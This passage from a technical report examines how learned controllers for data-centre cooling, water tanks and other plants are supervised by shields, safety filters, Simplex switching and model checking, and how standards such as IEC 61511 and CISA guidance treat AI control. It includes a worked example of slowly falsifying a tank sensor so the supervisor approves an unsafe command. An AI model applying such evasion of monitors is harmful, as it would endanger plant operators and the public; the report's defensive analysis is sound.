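Luo and colleagues also found missing data, stuck sensors, physically impossible values, and sensors whose units differed from those in the constraints. A unit error can disable a limit without any visible fault. If the upper limit is 45°F and the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 20°C (68°F) passes the check because the reading of 20 is below 45. The team compiled a checklist of such problems at the first site, which made the work at the second much quicker.

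### Networks that ignored the actions

Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the actions. They were trained on the rule-based controller's logs, in which many settings never changed, so the weather and the cooling load were enough for accurate predictions. Such a network cannot help choose an action because it makes the same prediction for all of them, and the safety filter then passes every candidate or rejects every candidate. The margin cannot be used to detect this problem, because ten networks with the same fault can still agree closely.

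Ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal the fault, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests for the networks, as programmers do for software. Each test changes one action, keeps everything else the same, and compares the change in the prediction with the change that experts and data suggest. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons of cooling (700 kilowatts), but less at 800 tons. A network that predicts no difference fails the test. The average error over a few dozen such relationships became the main criterion for deploying a new network.

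To pass the tests, the team reduced the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and used different subsets of these for different predictions. The predictions became somewhat less accurate overall but responded better to the actions. Some relationships were still missing, such as the effect of the number of condenser water pumps on energy use. The team then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which had varied the settings of a working plant, and discarded the rule-based controller's logs, which were about ten times as large.

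A chiller must not switch on or off more than once every two hours, so stopping one safely requires predicting whether the others can meet demand for that long. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues wrote rules for the number of running chillers and let BCOOLER choose the remaining settings.

### A new policy every day

The BCOOLER team retrained its networks every day on all the data collected so far, whereas the pump controller of Islam and colleagues was a frozen policy. The plant therefore ran under a series of slightly different controllers over three months. Retraining helps when equipment ages or a technician cleans a fouled heat exchanger, since the networks can learn the new behaviour. However, a test of one day's networks does not cover the next day's.

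For this reason, the trials provide little evidence of how a fixed policy would perform after three months without retraining. More data may explain why the savings increased during the trials, but Luo and colleagues also mention software fixes and cooler weather.

Retraining the networks did not change the limits in the configuration, but it could change the predictions used to check whether an action met them. An action that passed the filter one day could therefore fail it the next, with the same limits and the same weather. Only the action constraints and the checks in the building management system were unaffected by changes in the networks.

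### Rehearsal in a digital twin

Engineers can also test a proposed action in a digital twin, a simulation of a particular plant, updated with sensor data. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform of this kind for data centres. It holds a collection of trained policies that can each propose an action. The twin simulates every proposal, and if one would violate a limit, the platform replaces it with the nearest safe action. The platform then selects the best candidate, and before the plant carries it out, an expert may approve it, change it or switch to a more cautious policy.

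This kind of projection is not guaranteed to prevent every violation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* describes a projection layer that reduced violations to an acceptable level but still needed a fallback for the cases it missed. In DCVerse, the expert and the cautious policies can serve as that fallback. However, an expert who must approve an action every few minutes has much the same task that Google's operators found too laborious.

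Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a digital twin of a real data centre. Air entering the servers had to stay between 18 and 27°C, with relative humidity between 30% and 60%. A learned controller for the air-handling units used 3.08% less energy than conventional rules, and one that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Both stayed within the limits throughout.

These figures come from the twin, not from the live plant. The controllers were also trained in the twin, so its errors affect both the policies and the test. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it with historical data and report errors of 0.5% to 2.9% for six quantities, including return temperatures and power use. They do not report errors for the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, which are the quantities with limits, so the finding of full compliance depends on predictions of unknown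 accuracy.

A digital twin built from operating logs can even get the direction of an effect wrong. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator for hotel cooling that looked up similar situations in the records. For 26 of 45 units, it predicted that energy use would fall as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the original data. The team corrected this, but abandoned the simulator in its next version and trained directly on recorded operation. BCOOLER's early networks had a related problem with a conventional controller's logs.

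*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark based on the liquid cooling of the Frontier supercomputer, sets out a path from a digital twin to live control. Engineers first develop the policy and its safety rules in the twin, then test them with real hardware. Next, they run the controller in shadow mode at a data centre, where it receives live data but the plant does not carry out its decisions. The controller then takes over in stages. Engineers can use shadow mode to check whether the controller's decisions look sensible, but not to see how the plant would respond to them.

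### Live systems since 2021

Live tests are still uncommon. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 used only simulation and five used physical hardware or a production site. Their counts are approximate because they classified the studies from their abstracts.

Meta runs one of the longest-running live systems. Its *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a policy trained in a simulator has controlled the airflow in one of the company's data centre regions since 2021, reducing supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average. The published temperature record stays within specification. The policy sets only the airflow, and the supply air must stay within fixed limits of 18 to 30°C and 13% to 80% humidity.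 This restricts what the policy can change, but too little airflow can still let hot air recirculate to the servers. Meta was extending the method to its other data centres in 2024.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence, from two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The controller learned entirely from past operating data and set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units. It ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 and reduced the units' energy use relative to the servers' consumption by 14% to 21%, without a safety violation. This figure excludes the chillers, which may have had to work slightly harder because the controller tended to open the water valves further.

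Zhan and colleagues wrote the temperature limits into the reward instead of a separate list of constraints. For each sensor in the aisles that supply cold air, the reward deducts a multiple of

ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature and ρ is the limit. This term is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Unlike the pump controller's penalty, it begins to rise before the limit, which encourages the controller to keep a margin. A large enough energy saving could still outweigh it.

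The data centre's operator added a safeguard by handing over control gradually. The controller could run only 4 of a room's 11 cooling units at first, then 6, and finally all 11. While it ran only 4, the other 7 could compensate for some of its mistakes. Temperatures stayed well below the limit throughout, so these results do not show how the controller would behave close to it.

Zhan and colleagues set a stricter limit of 22°C in a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Their controller stayed within this limit in three six-hour runs at different server loads. Two other learning methods saved energy but controlled temperature poorly. The success in the data centre therefore depended on the training method as well as the penalty, and may not carry over to other controllers with similar rewards.

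In homes, the supervisor can be a single rule. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, a heating controller ran in occupied housing under a fixed safety layer that prohibited thermostat settings below 17°C. This rule needs no prediction, so a bad model cannot make it fail. It guarantees the setting but not the room temperature, which can still fall below 17°C if the heating breaks down. The controller also began by imitating the previous one, so residents were not subjected to random exploration.

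The hotel system of Ali and colleagues has a fuller set of fixed rules, none of which contains a learned part. One limits how far a valve can move in each five-minute step:

new position = previous position + (proposed − previous), with the change limited to ±10 points

One rule limits how far a valve can move in each step. If the valve is 30% open and the controller proposes 80%, the command is 40%, and reaching 80% takes at least 25 minutes. The limit prevents sudden movements but also delays large corrections that a hot room may need. A second rule makes the valve hold its position for three steps and ignores changes of less than 2 points.

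Other rules decide whether the controller may operate a unit. It can take over after at least five hours in shadow mode if its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or if an operator approves. The conventional controller automatically resumes control if the measured rate reaches 60%. These thresholds are lenient, since a unit could be in violation more than half the time before that happened.

The hotel system has run in shadow mode on 104 units since 19 September 2026 and has not yet controlled a valve. Ali and colleagues state that they have not established any effect on comfort or energy use. They plan a live trial with alternating days, the design Luo and colleagues used. They estimate that measuring a 10% saving to within half its value at 68% confidence would take about four weeks, and that a 5% saving would take about four months.

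## When a supervisor can keep the limits and when it cannot

Of the eight supervised systems in this table, only the household batteries and the road junction finished their tests with almost no violations of the limits their supervisors checked.

| Case | Source of the rules | Look-ahead | Fallback action | Kind of test | Remaining violations | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
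| D-Town pumps | programmer's tiers of rules | recent trend, hours not stated | pump command set by the rule | one simulated week | 15% of tank-hours | normalised cost up 30% |
| Laboratory water network | level limits and a simple tank model | one step (1 minute) | permitted flow, in the later version the closest to the proposal | three laboratory runs | limits crossed in one run | not reported |
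| Power grid | thermal limits, checked in a simulator | one step (5 minutes) | relieving action or no action | 20 simulated line outages | average peak loading 1.14 | none visible; reward rose in runs without outages |
| Household batteries | energy reserve calculated from forecasts | one hour | closest safe action | 50 simulated days | practically none | daily cost up 1% |
| Mobile antennas | formulas chosen by the operator, model from training data | several steps in the model | an action that is not blocked | simulated city | 18.4% of states | none visible; reward rose 68.5% |
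| Road junction | hand-drawn Petri net | one step, with a proof for all later steps | neutral action | 200 simulated runs per controller | no conflicting green lights | not measured |
| Google's data centres | operators' constraints | not reported | the site's conventional rules | live operation | not reported | not measured |
| Commercial cooling plants | constraints from operators and supplier | 15 minutes | rule-based controller | two live trials of three months | about as many as the old controller | not measured |

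The violation figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The battery and junction supervisors had clean results because they make sure that a safe action will still exist later, and because their models covered everything that could happen in the tests. The battery supervisor checks that the household could still get through an hour without the grid, and in the junction's net a green light can always return to red. Both plants are easier to supervise than a power grid, however, since batteries behave almost linearly and the net describes lamps instead of traffic.

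### Four conditions for a guarantee

Let f(x, a, w) be the state that follows when the plant is in state x, the supervisor sends action a, and the outside world contributes w, such as an hour's demand. The set W contains every value of w that the engineer allows for, and R is the set of recoverable states. The supervisor sends an action only if

f(x, a, w) ∈ R for every w in W

Every state in R is within the limits and has at least one action that passes this test, since otherwise it would not be recoverable. If the plant starts in R, taking such an action at each step keeps it in R, and therefore within the limits, for as long as it runs.

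The argument needs four conditions:

- The present state is recoverable.
- The fallback action leads to another recoverable state.
- The model bounds the real plant, so that the next state is always one that f predicts for some w in W. This includes machines that obey their commands.
- The sensors report the state correctly, or with an error that the supervisor allows for.

Most of the supervisors in the table fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The correction tier in D-Town acts only after a tank has left its safe band. After a line outage, a power grid may be beyond recovery before the controller proposes anything, and falling back to doing nothing can leave an overload in place. The antenna shield relies on a model built from training records, which may not include everything the network can do.

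Sometimes R is empty because the specification cannot be satisfied. Nikou and colleagues point out that an operator may choose a formula that leaves no safe path through the antenna model, so the shield would have to block every action. When this happens, they change the formula by trial and error until some safe paths exist, and they are looking for a way to automate this.

### The example tank at 0.31

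The example tank shows how a supervisor can approve an action that makes a violation unavoidable. Its safe band is 0.2 to 0.8, customers draw between 0.04 and 0.10 an hour, and the pump adds 0.12 an hour, starting one hour after the command. Suppose the pump is idle, the level is 0.31, and the learned controller proposes "off". A supervisor with a one-hour look-ahead calculates the lowest possible next level:

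0.31 − 0.10 = 0.21

This is within the band, so the supervisor permits "off". The pump therefore stays idle for a second hour, and the level can fall to

0.21 − 0.10 = 0.11

No command the supervisor gives after the first hour can prevent this, because the pump would not respond until the third. The one-hour check always permits both "on" and "off" or rejects both, because the level an hour from now depends on the previous command rather than the current one.

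A two-hour look-ahead does distinguish them. Write x for the present level, with the pump idle. After "off", the lowest possible levels are x − 0.10 and then x − 0.20. The second must be at least 0.20, so "off" is safe only from 0.40 upward. After "on", the lowest levels are x − 0.10 and then

x − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.12 = x − 0.08

The first is lower, so "on" is safe at 0.30 or above. At 0.31, the supervisor should therefore replace "off" with "on". An idle tank at 0.29 is still within its band but is no longer recoverable.

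The same calculation for the upper limit and for a running pump gives a complete set of rules:

| Pump in the coming hour | "Off" is safe | "On" is safe | Recoverable levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.76 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Running | 0.28 to 0.72 | 0.20 to 0.64 | 0.20 to 0.72 |

For example, if the level is 0.64, the pump is running and the command is "on", low demand can raise the level by 0.08 in each of the next two hours, to exactly 0.80.

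It remains to show that no trouble waits in the third hour. There are four cases:

- Idle and "off": the next level is between 0.30 and 0.76, with the pump idle.
- Idle and "on": the next level is between 0.20 and 0.72, with the pump running.
- Running and "off": the next level is between 0.30 and 0.80, with the pump idle.
- Running and "on": the next level is between 0.22 and 0.72, with the pump running.

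All of these are recoverable, so a supervisor that follows the table keeps the tank within its band indefinitely. The learned controller still has a good deal of freedom, because both commands are safe from 0.40 to 0.76 when the pump is idle and from 0.28 to 0.64 when it is running, a range of 0.36 in each case.

A vaguer model reduces this freedom. If the engineer knows only that demand is between 0 and 0.11, both ranges shrink to 0.26. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some plant that fits the model and everything observed so far. Needless overrides therefore come from the model. Pranger and colleagues warn that such overrides can worsen performance on both the shield's objective and the controller's.

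### How far ahead is far enough

A two-hour look-ahead is enough for the example tank because the running pump always adds more than customers draw. Suppose demand reaches 0.15 for three hours on hot evenings. Even with the pump running, the level falls by 0.03 an hour, so the tank must start the peak at 0.29 or higher. A two-hour check at the start of the peak would accept 0.27, because the level would still be 0.21 after two hours, but it would drop to 0.18 in the third. The look-ahead has to cover the whole period in which demand can exceed the pump's supply.

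A longer look-ahead does not help when a plant is too hard to control, as with the smaller tank described earlier. When its pump is idle, "on" can be safe only at or below 0.55 and "off" only at or above 0.60, so neither command is safe between these levels.

Malik lists the one-step look-ahead as one limitation of the power-grid design and recommends predicting several steps ahead, particularly for overloads that spread with a delay. On a real grid, the check would also need a simulator that runs fast enough and either predicts accurately or reliably overestimates the danger.

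Longer look-ahead takes more computing. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that the computation needed to build a shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the states and actions. It proposes analysing the safety of actions during operation instead, concentrating on the states in which the controller will have to make a decision. Each calculation is fairly small, and several can run in parallel. This would suit a water network, where the supervisor has an hour between commands. However, the paper says safety is guaranteed only "in the absence of uncertainties".

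### Switching to a trusted controller in time

The Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but may be unsafe, with a simpler baseline controller that engineers have proved safe. A decision module transfers control to the baseline when the advanced controller's next action would take the plant to a state from which the baseline could no longer guarantee safety. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) adapted this design to neural networks in *Neural Simplex Architecture*.

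The decision module looks only one step ahead, which is enough because it compares the next state with the recoverable region instead of the safety limits. For the tank at 0.31, it would check whether an idle tank at 0.21 is recoverable and reject "off" because it is not. Designers have to work out the region beforehand, so the long look-ahead takes place during design.

The recoverable region also depends on the baseline controller. In Simplex, a state counts as recoverable only if this controller can keep the plant safe from there, which is stricter than requiring that some sequence of actions could. Suppose the baseline for the example tank orders "on" below 0.50 and "off" otherwise. It can keep the tank safe from every recoverable level in the table above. If the threshold is 0.35 instead, the baseline eventually orders "off" in an idle tank between 0.35 and 0.40, and high demand then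 takes the level below 0.20. Demand can cause this from any starting level, so the baseline has no recoverable region. It might still run for months without a violation if demand is usually moderate.

In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in control permanently after a handover, so a pump network would lose the learned controller's savings after the first unsafe proposal. Phan and colleagues let the neural controller return when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another handover within a set number of steps, or when the plant is far enough from the switching boundary. Both conditions are stricter than safety alone, which prevents constant switching. In the cooling trials of Luo and colleagues, an operator had to flip a switch before the learned controller could resume.

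While the baseline is in control, Phan and colleagues retrain the network. The network keeps proposing actions, but these run only in simulation, where unrecoverable ones receive a large penalty. To see whether such penalties help, the researchers used two learning algorithms to train policies to balance an inverted pendulum, then tested each policy from 1,000 starting positions. Policies trained only on the safe replacement actions made an unrecoverable proposal in every test run, while those trained on penalised proposals made none.

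This is strong evidence that a learner should learn from its own mistakes, at least on a small and well-understood machine. The larger case studies were a rover and an artificial pancreas, so they do not show that the design works on infrastructure. Phan and colleagues also assume that both controllers can observe the full state. They note that a program can often reconstruct missing parts of the state from past states and actions, but that this is error-prone. In the example tank, the state includes the pending pump command. If the decision module has the wrong record of that command, it may use the wrong row of the table.

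### Who checks the supervisor?

A proof about the tank establishes which commands are safe, but someone must also show that the supervisor's program sends only those commands. Shield software derives the permitted actions from the specification automatically, while engineers using Simplex must certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance. A BDI agent's rules are written by hand. Islam and colleagues report no formal check of their agent's rules and plan to keep tuning them, and each change could introduce an error.

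Model checking searches exhaustively for such errors. A model checker explores every sequence of inputs that its model allows and every order in which the agent could process them. It checks whether a stated property holds in each run and, if it doesn't, outputs the run that violated it. Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs, has an extension for BDI agents.

The properties can refer to the agent's beliefs and actions. One for the example tank is

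G((B low ∧ B idle) → (¬hourEnd U sent(on)))

Here B means "the agent believes", "low" means a level below 0.40, and U means "until". The formula requires that whenever the agent believes the level is low and the pump is idle, it sends "on" before the hour ends. Replacing the part after the arrow with F sent(on), or "eventually sends on", would make the requirement too weak, because an agent that waited three hours would still satisfy the formula.

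Suppose an agent last recorded a level of 0.41, and the tank has since fallen to 0.35. The new reading and the controller's proposal of "off" arrive almost together. If the agent processes the reading first, it overrides the proposal. If it processes the proposal first, it uses the old level of 0.41 and accepts "off", and the tank can then fall to 0.15. Ordinary tests may miss this failure because they happen to deliver the reading first every time. A model checker tries both orders and reports the failure, if the engineer's model allows the proposal to be processed first.

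To keep the number of cases finite, the engineer divides each measurement into ranges. The thresholds in the table for the example tank give nine ranges, including those outside the band. With two pump states and two proposals, there are 36 situations an hour. For D-Town, even five ranges per tank would give

5⁷ × 32 × 32 = 80 million

combinations of tank levels, pump states and proposals, before the checker considers how one hour follows another. Checking each zone separately would reduce this greatly, but only where the rules for different zones do not interact.

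Model checking proves that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs. It does not prove that the beliefs are true, that the pump starts when commanded, or that 0.40 is the right threshold. If a burst main raises the draw to 0.15 per hour, an idle tank at 0.40 can fall to 0.10 in two hours after the supervisor accepts "off", even though the agent has followed its verified program exactly.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of proof. The model checker shows that the agent sends only commands from the table of safe commands, and the calculation for the tank shows that these commands keep the level within its band. The combined result depends on assumptions about demand, delay, the pump and the sensor, and a separate program can monitor some of these. For instance, if the level in an idle tank falls by more than 0.10 in an hour, either demand has exceeded its bound or the sensor is wrong.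 The program raises an alarm only after an assumption has failed, but operators may still have time to act.

### False readings

A false reading can mislead controller and supervisor alike. If the error has a known maximum e, the supervisor can allow for it by raising every lower threshold by e and reducing every upper threshold by e. In the example tank, the range in which the controller has a free choice then shrinks to

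0.36 − 2e

With an error of up to 0.05, the range in which the learned controller decides is 0.26 wide. If the error can reach 0.18, that range disappears and the supervisor makes every decision. If the error can be larger still, no choice of thresholds guarantees safety.

An attacker has no reason to keep the error below such a maximum. A plausibility check catches crude falsification, such as a reading that stays at 0.51 for two hours while the pump is idle. That reading must be false, because customers always draw at least 0.04 an hour. A slow change is harder to detect. Suppose the pump is idle at 0.71, demand is 0.08 an hour, and the attacker adds 0.03 to the error every hour. The reported level falls by a believable 0.05 an hour. After five hours, the tank is at 0.31 but the sensor reports 0.46. If the controller then proposes "off", the supervisor approves it, and two hours later the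 tank is at 0.15.

A second, independent measurement, such as a pressure reading from under the tank or a comparison of inflow and outflow, would reveal this. CISA and its partners recommend alternatives that include vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and the operators' own senses. Giving the supervisor a different level sensor from the controller's would also help, since the attacker would then have to falsify both. Two sensors on the same compromised network offer much less protection than two on separate networks.

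A supervisor can make an attack worse. Salaorni (2021) connected a deep Q-network to DHALSIM, a simulator of a water network and its digital control equipment, to keep the network under control during attacks. A controller trained this way might learn to rely less on a falsified sensor. Suppose the example tank is at 0.25 with the pump running, the attacker changes the reading to 0.70, and the controller correctly proposes "on". A supervisor that uses the false reading changes the command to "off", since "on" is unsafe above 0.64. At the highest demand the level then goes to 0.27 and 0.17, so the override causes the violation. This is a calculated example, and experiments on supervised controllers under attack would be needed to show how often this happens.

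Attackers can also target the software around the sensors. In the pump system, any program able to change the files that link the controller and the Jason agent could alter the data the supervisor receives. In the antenna system, the controller and the shield's model are built from the same training records, so false records could teach the controller an unsafe action and also make that action look safe in the model.

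### Quantities missing from the rules

Correct sensors and a verified program do not help if the rules omit a quantity that matters, as the D-Town rules omit the level of Tank 6. A model checker would not report the omission unless someone had written a property about that tank. In the antenna shield, the operator's choice of formula also determines which measurements the model leaves out.

Malik's description of the grid supervisor covers more dangers than its formula for accepting an action. Malik lists thermal overloads, voltage limit violations and islanding, in which part of the grid becomes separated, as dangers that can cause blackouts, and writes in one passage that the supervisor also rejects actions that lead to islanding. But the formula includes only line loading. If the program follows the formula, it would accept an action that cuts off a customer as long as every line stays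 below its limit.

Engineers can catch many omissions by listing every physical limit of the plant beside the rules that use it. In D-Town, Tank 6 would have no rules beside it. Engineers can also compare the rules with the controller's reward, because a quantity important enough to penalise in training probably belongs in the supervisor. Neither check catches a danger that nobody has thought of, which is one reason to keep protection that works on a different principle.

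### What standards and official guidance ask for

Functional-safety standards have long dealt with the risk that one fault disables both control and protection. IEC 61508 is the general international standard, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Under IEC 61511, if a plant's ordinary control system does not meet the standard, it must be separate enough from the safety system that a control failure cannot compromise protection. Engineers must also look for common causes of failure, such as a shared sensor, valve or power supply.

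By this test, the pump supervisor is part of the control system. It uses the same level readings as the learned controller and acts through the same pumps. A float switch with its own wiring is much closer to what the standard means by independent protection.

The lowest of the four safety integrity levels requires at least a tenfold reduction in risk, and an ordinary control system can be credited with at most a tenfold reduction. The BDI agent reduced violations in D-Town by a factor of only about 1.6. The comparison is rough because the standard concerns dangerous events, and a tank at 0.19 is hardly dangerous. But it also suggests that such a supervisor is better suited to reducing everyday violations than to preventing disasters.

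The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners covers ways to take a system out of AI control in more depth than separation within the control system. Besides the failsafes and human oversight mentioned earlier, it advises operators to send data from the operational network to AI systems without giving those systems permanent access to the network. This works for an AI program that only gives advice, but a learned controller has to send commands back, so its connection needs stronger protection.

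The agencies urge particular caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also ask operators to record AI decisions under a different identity from human users and other machines. In a supervised plant, the log should therefore record the controller's proposal separately from the supervisor's command, so that an investigator can tell which program caused a violation.

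According to the guidance, large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A symbolic supervisor with fixed rules avoids that objection, but this does not make it a certified safety system. CISA and its partners note that current AI standards are written mainly for office and business computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure.

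They also point out that adding AI to a plant creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and want operators to include these in their safety procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. Those procedures should cover the supervisor too. If its program hangs after sending "on", the learned controller can no longer stop the pump, and operators need a way to stop it that bypasses both programs.

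## Changing the safety limits without retraining

A water utility that wants fuller tanks in summer can change the supervisor's specification without retraining the learned controller. Islam and colleagues give this as a reason for writing limits as rules, although they never changed a limit in their test. Editing a number takes a minute, but other numbers usually depend on it, and the plant may be in a state the new limit does not allow. The learned controller also still acts as it was trained to, so the supervisor may have to override it much more often.

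### Four kinds of change

How much work a change causes depends on what changes. These examples use the tank from earlier sections.

| Change | Example | Edit | Recalculate | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New number in an existing rule | lower limit rises from 0.2 to 0.35 | the limit | thresholds for "on" and "off" | nothing at first |
| New rule on a measured quantity | pump must be idle from 17:00 to 19:00 | the list of rules | thresholds, and conflicts with other rules | nothing at first |
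| New quantity | water pressure at customers' taps | sensors, rules and plant model | every threshold that affects pressure | learned models that must predict it, and the controller if it is to respond to it |
| Changed plant | a worn pump delivers less water | the plant model | thresholds, although the limits are the same | nothing at first, but the Q-values are out of date |

Luo and colleagues kept the cooling plants' safety limits in a configuration separate from the neural networks, so engineers could change a limit's value without retraining. Adding a limit on a new sensor reading would have required training, because the safety filter needs a prediction of every reading it checks.

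### Raising the tank's lower limit

When the pump is idle, the tank can lose 0.20 before a later command takes effect, so "off" is safe only if the level is at least 0.20 above the lower limit. For "on", the margin is 0.10. Raising the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.35 moves the threshold for "off" from 0.40 to 0.55 and the threshold for "on" from 0.30 to 0.45. The lower thresholds for a running pump also rise by 0.15, and the upper thresholds don't change.

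| Pump in the coming hour | "Off" is safe | "On" is safe | Recoverable levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| Running | 0.43 to 0.72 | 0.35 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.72 |

Both commands are now safe over a range of 0.21 instead of 0.36, so the learned controller has less freedom. Raising the lower limit to 0.56 shrinks this range to a single level. If the limit is any higher, an idle tank can be at a level where neither command is safe, and the operator has to reduce the limit or get a faster pump.

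The Jason plan at the start of the report contains the threshold 0.40 but not the limit 0.2 it came from. An operator who searched the program for the old limit would not find it, and the supervisor would go on accepting "off" at 0.40, from where the tank can fall to 0.20. It is safer to store the limit as a belief and let the plan calculate the threshold:

```
// Illustration only: the limit is a belief, not part of the plan
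+proposal(Hour, off) : level(L) & lower_limit(M) & L < M + 0.20 & pump(off)
    <- command(on).
```

The operator can then change the limit by replacing one belief while the agent is running. The agent should accept this belief only from the operator, because an attacker could otherwise disable the rule by setting the limit to 0.

### Phasing in a tighter limit

Suppose the new limit takes effect while the pump is idle and the level is 0.40. This state was recoverable under the old limit but is not under the new one. If the supervisor orders "on" at once and demand is at its highest, the level falls to 0.30 in the first hour and then rises to 0.32, 0.34 and 0.36. It is below the new limit for about three hours. At the lowest demand, the level would go to 0.36 and then 0.44 without a breach, but no command can rule out a breach.

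The supervisor can avoid this by keeping the old limit in force and ordering "on" until the tank reaches a level that is recoverable under the new limit. The worst starting point is an idle tank at 0.30, which can fall to 0.20 and then gain only 0.02 an hour. It passes 0.35 after nine hours, so if the new limit has to apply from 18:00, the supervisor must start preparing at 09:00. Lowering the limit needs no preparation, because every recoverable state stays recoverable.

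*Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021) covers replacing a drone's control program, and formally requires that the system always satisfy either the old specification or the new one. The method also needs a function that sets the new program's starting state from the old program's current state. For a BDI agent, this function would have to cover intentions. Otherwise, an agent that was refilling the tank to 0.40 would stop the pump too early for the new limit.

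The same problem arises with shields, because a new shield may have no safe action for the present state. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) calls this the safe handover problem and solves it for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Each shield treats everything beyond the range of the robot's sensors as unsafe, so it can keep the robot within the area already observed for as long as necessary. The robot keeps its old shield until a new one covers its position.

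### Adding a rule

A new rule can conflict with an old one even if it is harmless by itself. Suppose the limits are 0.2 and 0.8 again, and the electricity supplier requires the pump to be idle from 17:00 to 19:00. Because of the delay, the commands at 16:00 and 17:00 must both be "off". If the pump is idle at 16:00 and the level is 0.45, the level rule permits "off". An hour later the level may have fallen to 0.35. The level rule then permits only "on", but the new rule permits only "off".

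Working backwards resolves the conflict by changing the afternoon thresholds to account for the two-hour evening rule. An idle tank at 16:00 can lose 0.30 before the pump may run again at 19:00, so it needs a level of at least 0.50. At 15:00, an idle tank below 0.60 needs an "on" command.

Corsi and colleagues automate this calculation. They compute one shield in advance for each rule that might apply. When the set of active rules changes, a program keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields permit, then removes any action that could lead to a state with no permitted action left. Ten possible rules require ten shields, whereas preparing for every combination would require 1,024. In the robot tests, the advance computation took a few minutes and each update took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. Computing each shield from scratch took up to five times as long. The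 tests produced no safety violations. The method does not change the learned policy.

At 17:00, a Jason agent with these conflicting rules would follow whichever one the programmer had listed first and break the other without raising an error.

Rules can also conflict without anyone editing them, when an assumption behind them fails. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The engineer assumes that high water and methane never occur together. GR(1), short for Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, is a restricted form of temporal logic suited to such cases. A GR(1) specification lists assumptions about the environment and the guarantees the system must provide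 as long as those assumptions hold.

If high water and methane do occur together, the repair works as follows:

1. A monitor detects the failed assumption and pauses the controller.
2. A program that learns logical rules from examples weakens the assumption until it fits what happened. Here it can simply drop it.
3. A second program checks whether the system can still provide every guarantee. If not, it produces an example of how the environment could force a violation.
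4. The learning program uses this example to weaken a guarantee. The pump now has to run at high water only when there is no methane.
5. The second program computes a new shield from the repaired specification.

Georgescu and colleagues trained controllers under the original assumption and then tested them in a simulated mine where it could fail. In results averaged over ten training runs, controllers with the repairing shield complied perfectly with the repaired rules, while those with fixed shields never achieved full compliance. A fixed program computed from the repaired rules, with no learned controller, complied just as well but had a lower average reward than the learned controller with the repairing shield (−1,018 compared with −765). Only the shield changed when the assumption failed, and Georgescu and colleagues describe no retraining at that point.

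But the repair changes what counts as compliance. Georgescu and colleagues weakened the pumping rule because they judged running the pump in methane more dangerous than high water. In a city's water network, somebody would have to set such priorities beforehand, and an operator should probably approve each repair before it takes effect. Searching for a repair can also be slow when the specification is large.

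### Adding a quantity

Islam and colleagues plan to add pressure limits to their pump supervisor. They would first have to obtain pressure readings, from sensors or from EPANET, and choose the junctions where the limits apply. The supervisor would also need an estimate of how each pump group affects pressure at those junctions. Without that estimate, an agent could check a pressure limit but could not determine which command to send when pressure is too low.

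For shields, an extra measurement also enlarges the model. A fourth measurement would increase the antenna model from 125 states to 625. The training records must contain the new measurement, and old records may lack it.

The learned controller can stay in place, but it has no input for pressure. It will therefore propose the same action in two situations that differ only in pressure, even if the supervisor accepts that action in one and rejects it in the other. Adding an input adds weights to the network, and those weights need training.

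### When the plant changes

Wear can make a supervisor unsafe even if its limits haven't changed. If the example tank's pump delivers 0.11 an hour instead of 0.12, "off" is no longer safe at 0.28 with the pump running, because the level may rise only to 0.29 and then fall to 0.19. The threshold must rise to 0.29. If the pump delivers only 0.09, the tank loses 0.01 an hour at the highest demand even with the pump always running, so no threshold can guarantee the limit unless such demand is known to be brief.

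Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, tested the effect of such changes on a simulated vehicle that had to reach a goal among ten obstacles. Its shield keeps the distance to each obstacle larger than the braking distance:

distance − m · v² / (2 · F) ≥ 0

Here m is the mass, v is the speed towards the obstacle and F is the braking force. With a mass of 1, a speed of 2 and a braking force of 2, the vehicle needs a distance of 1 to stop. If wear halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to 2, and a shield that still uses the old force brakes too late.

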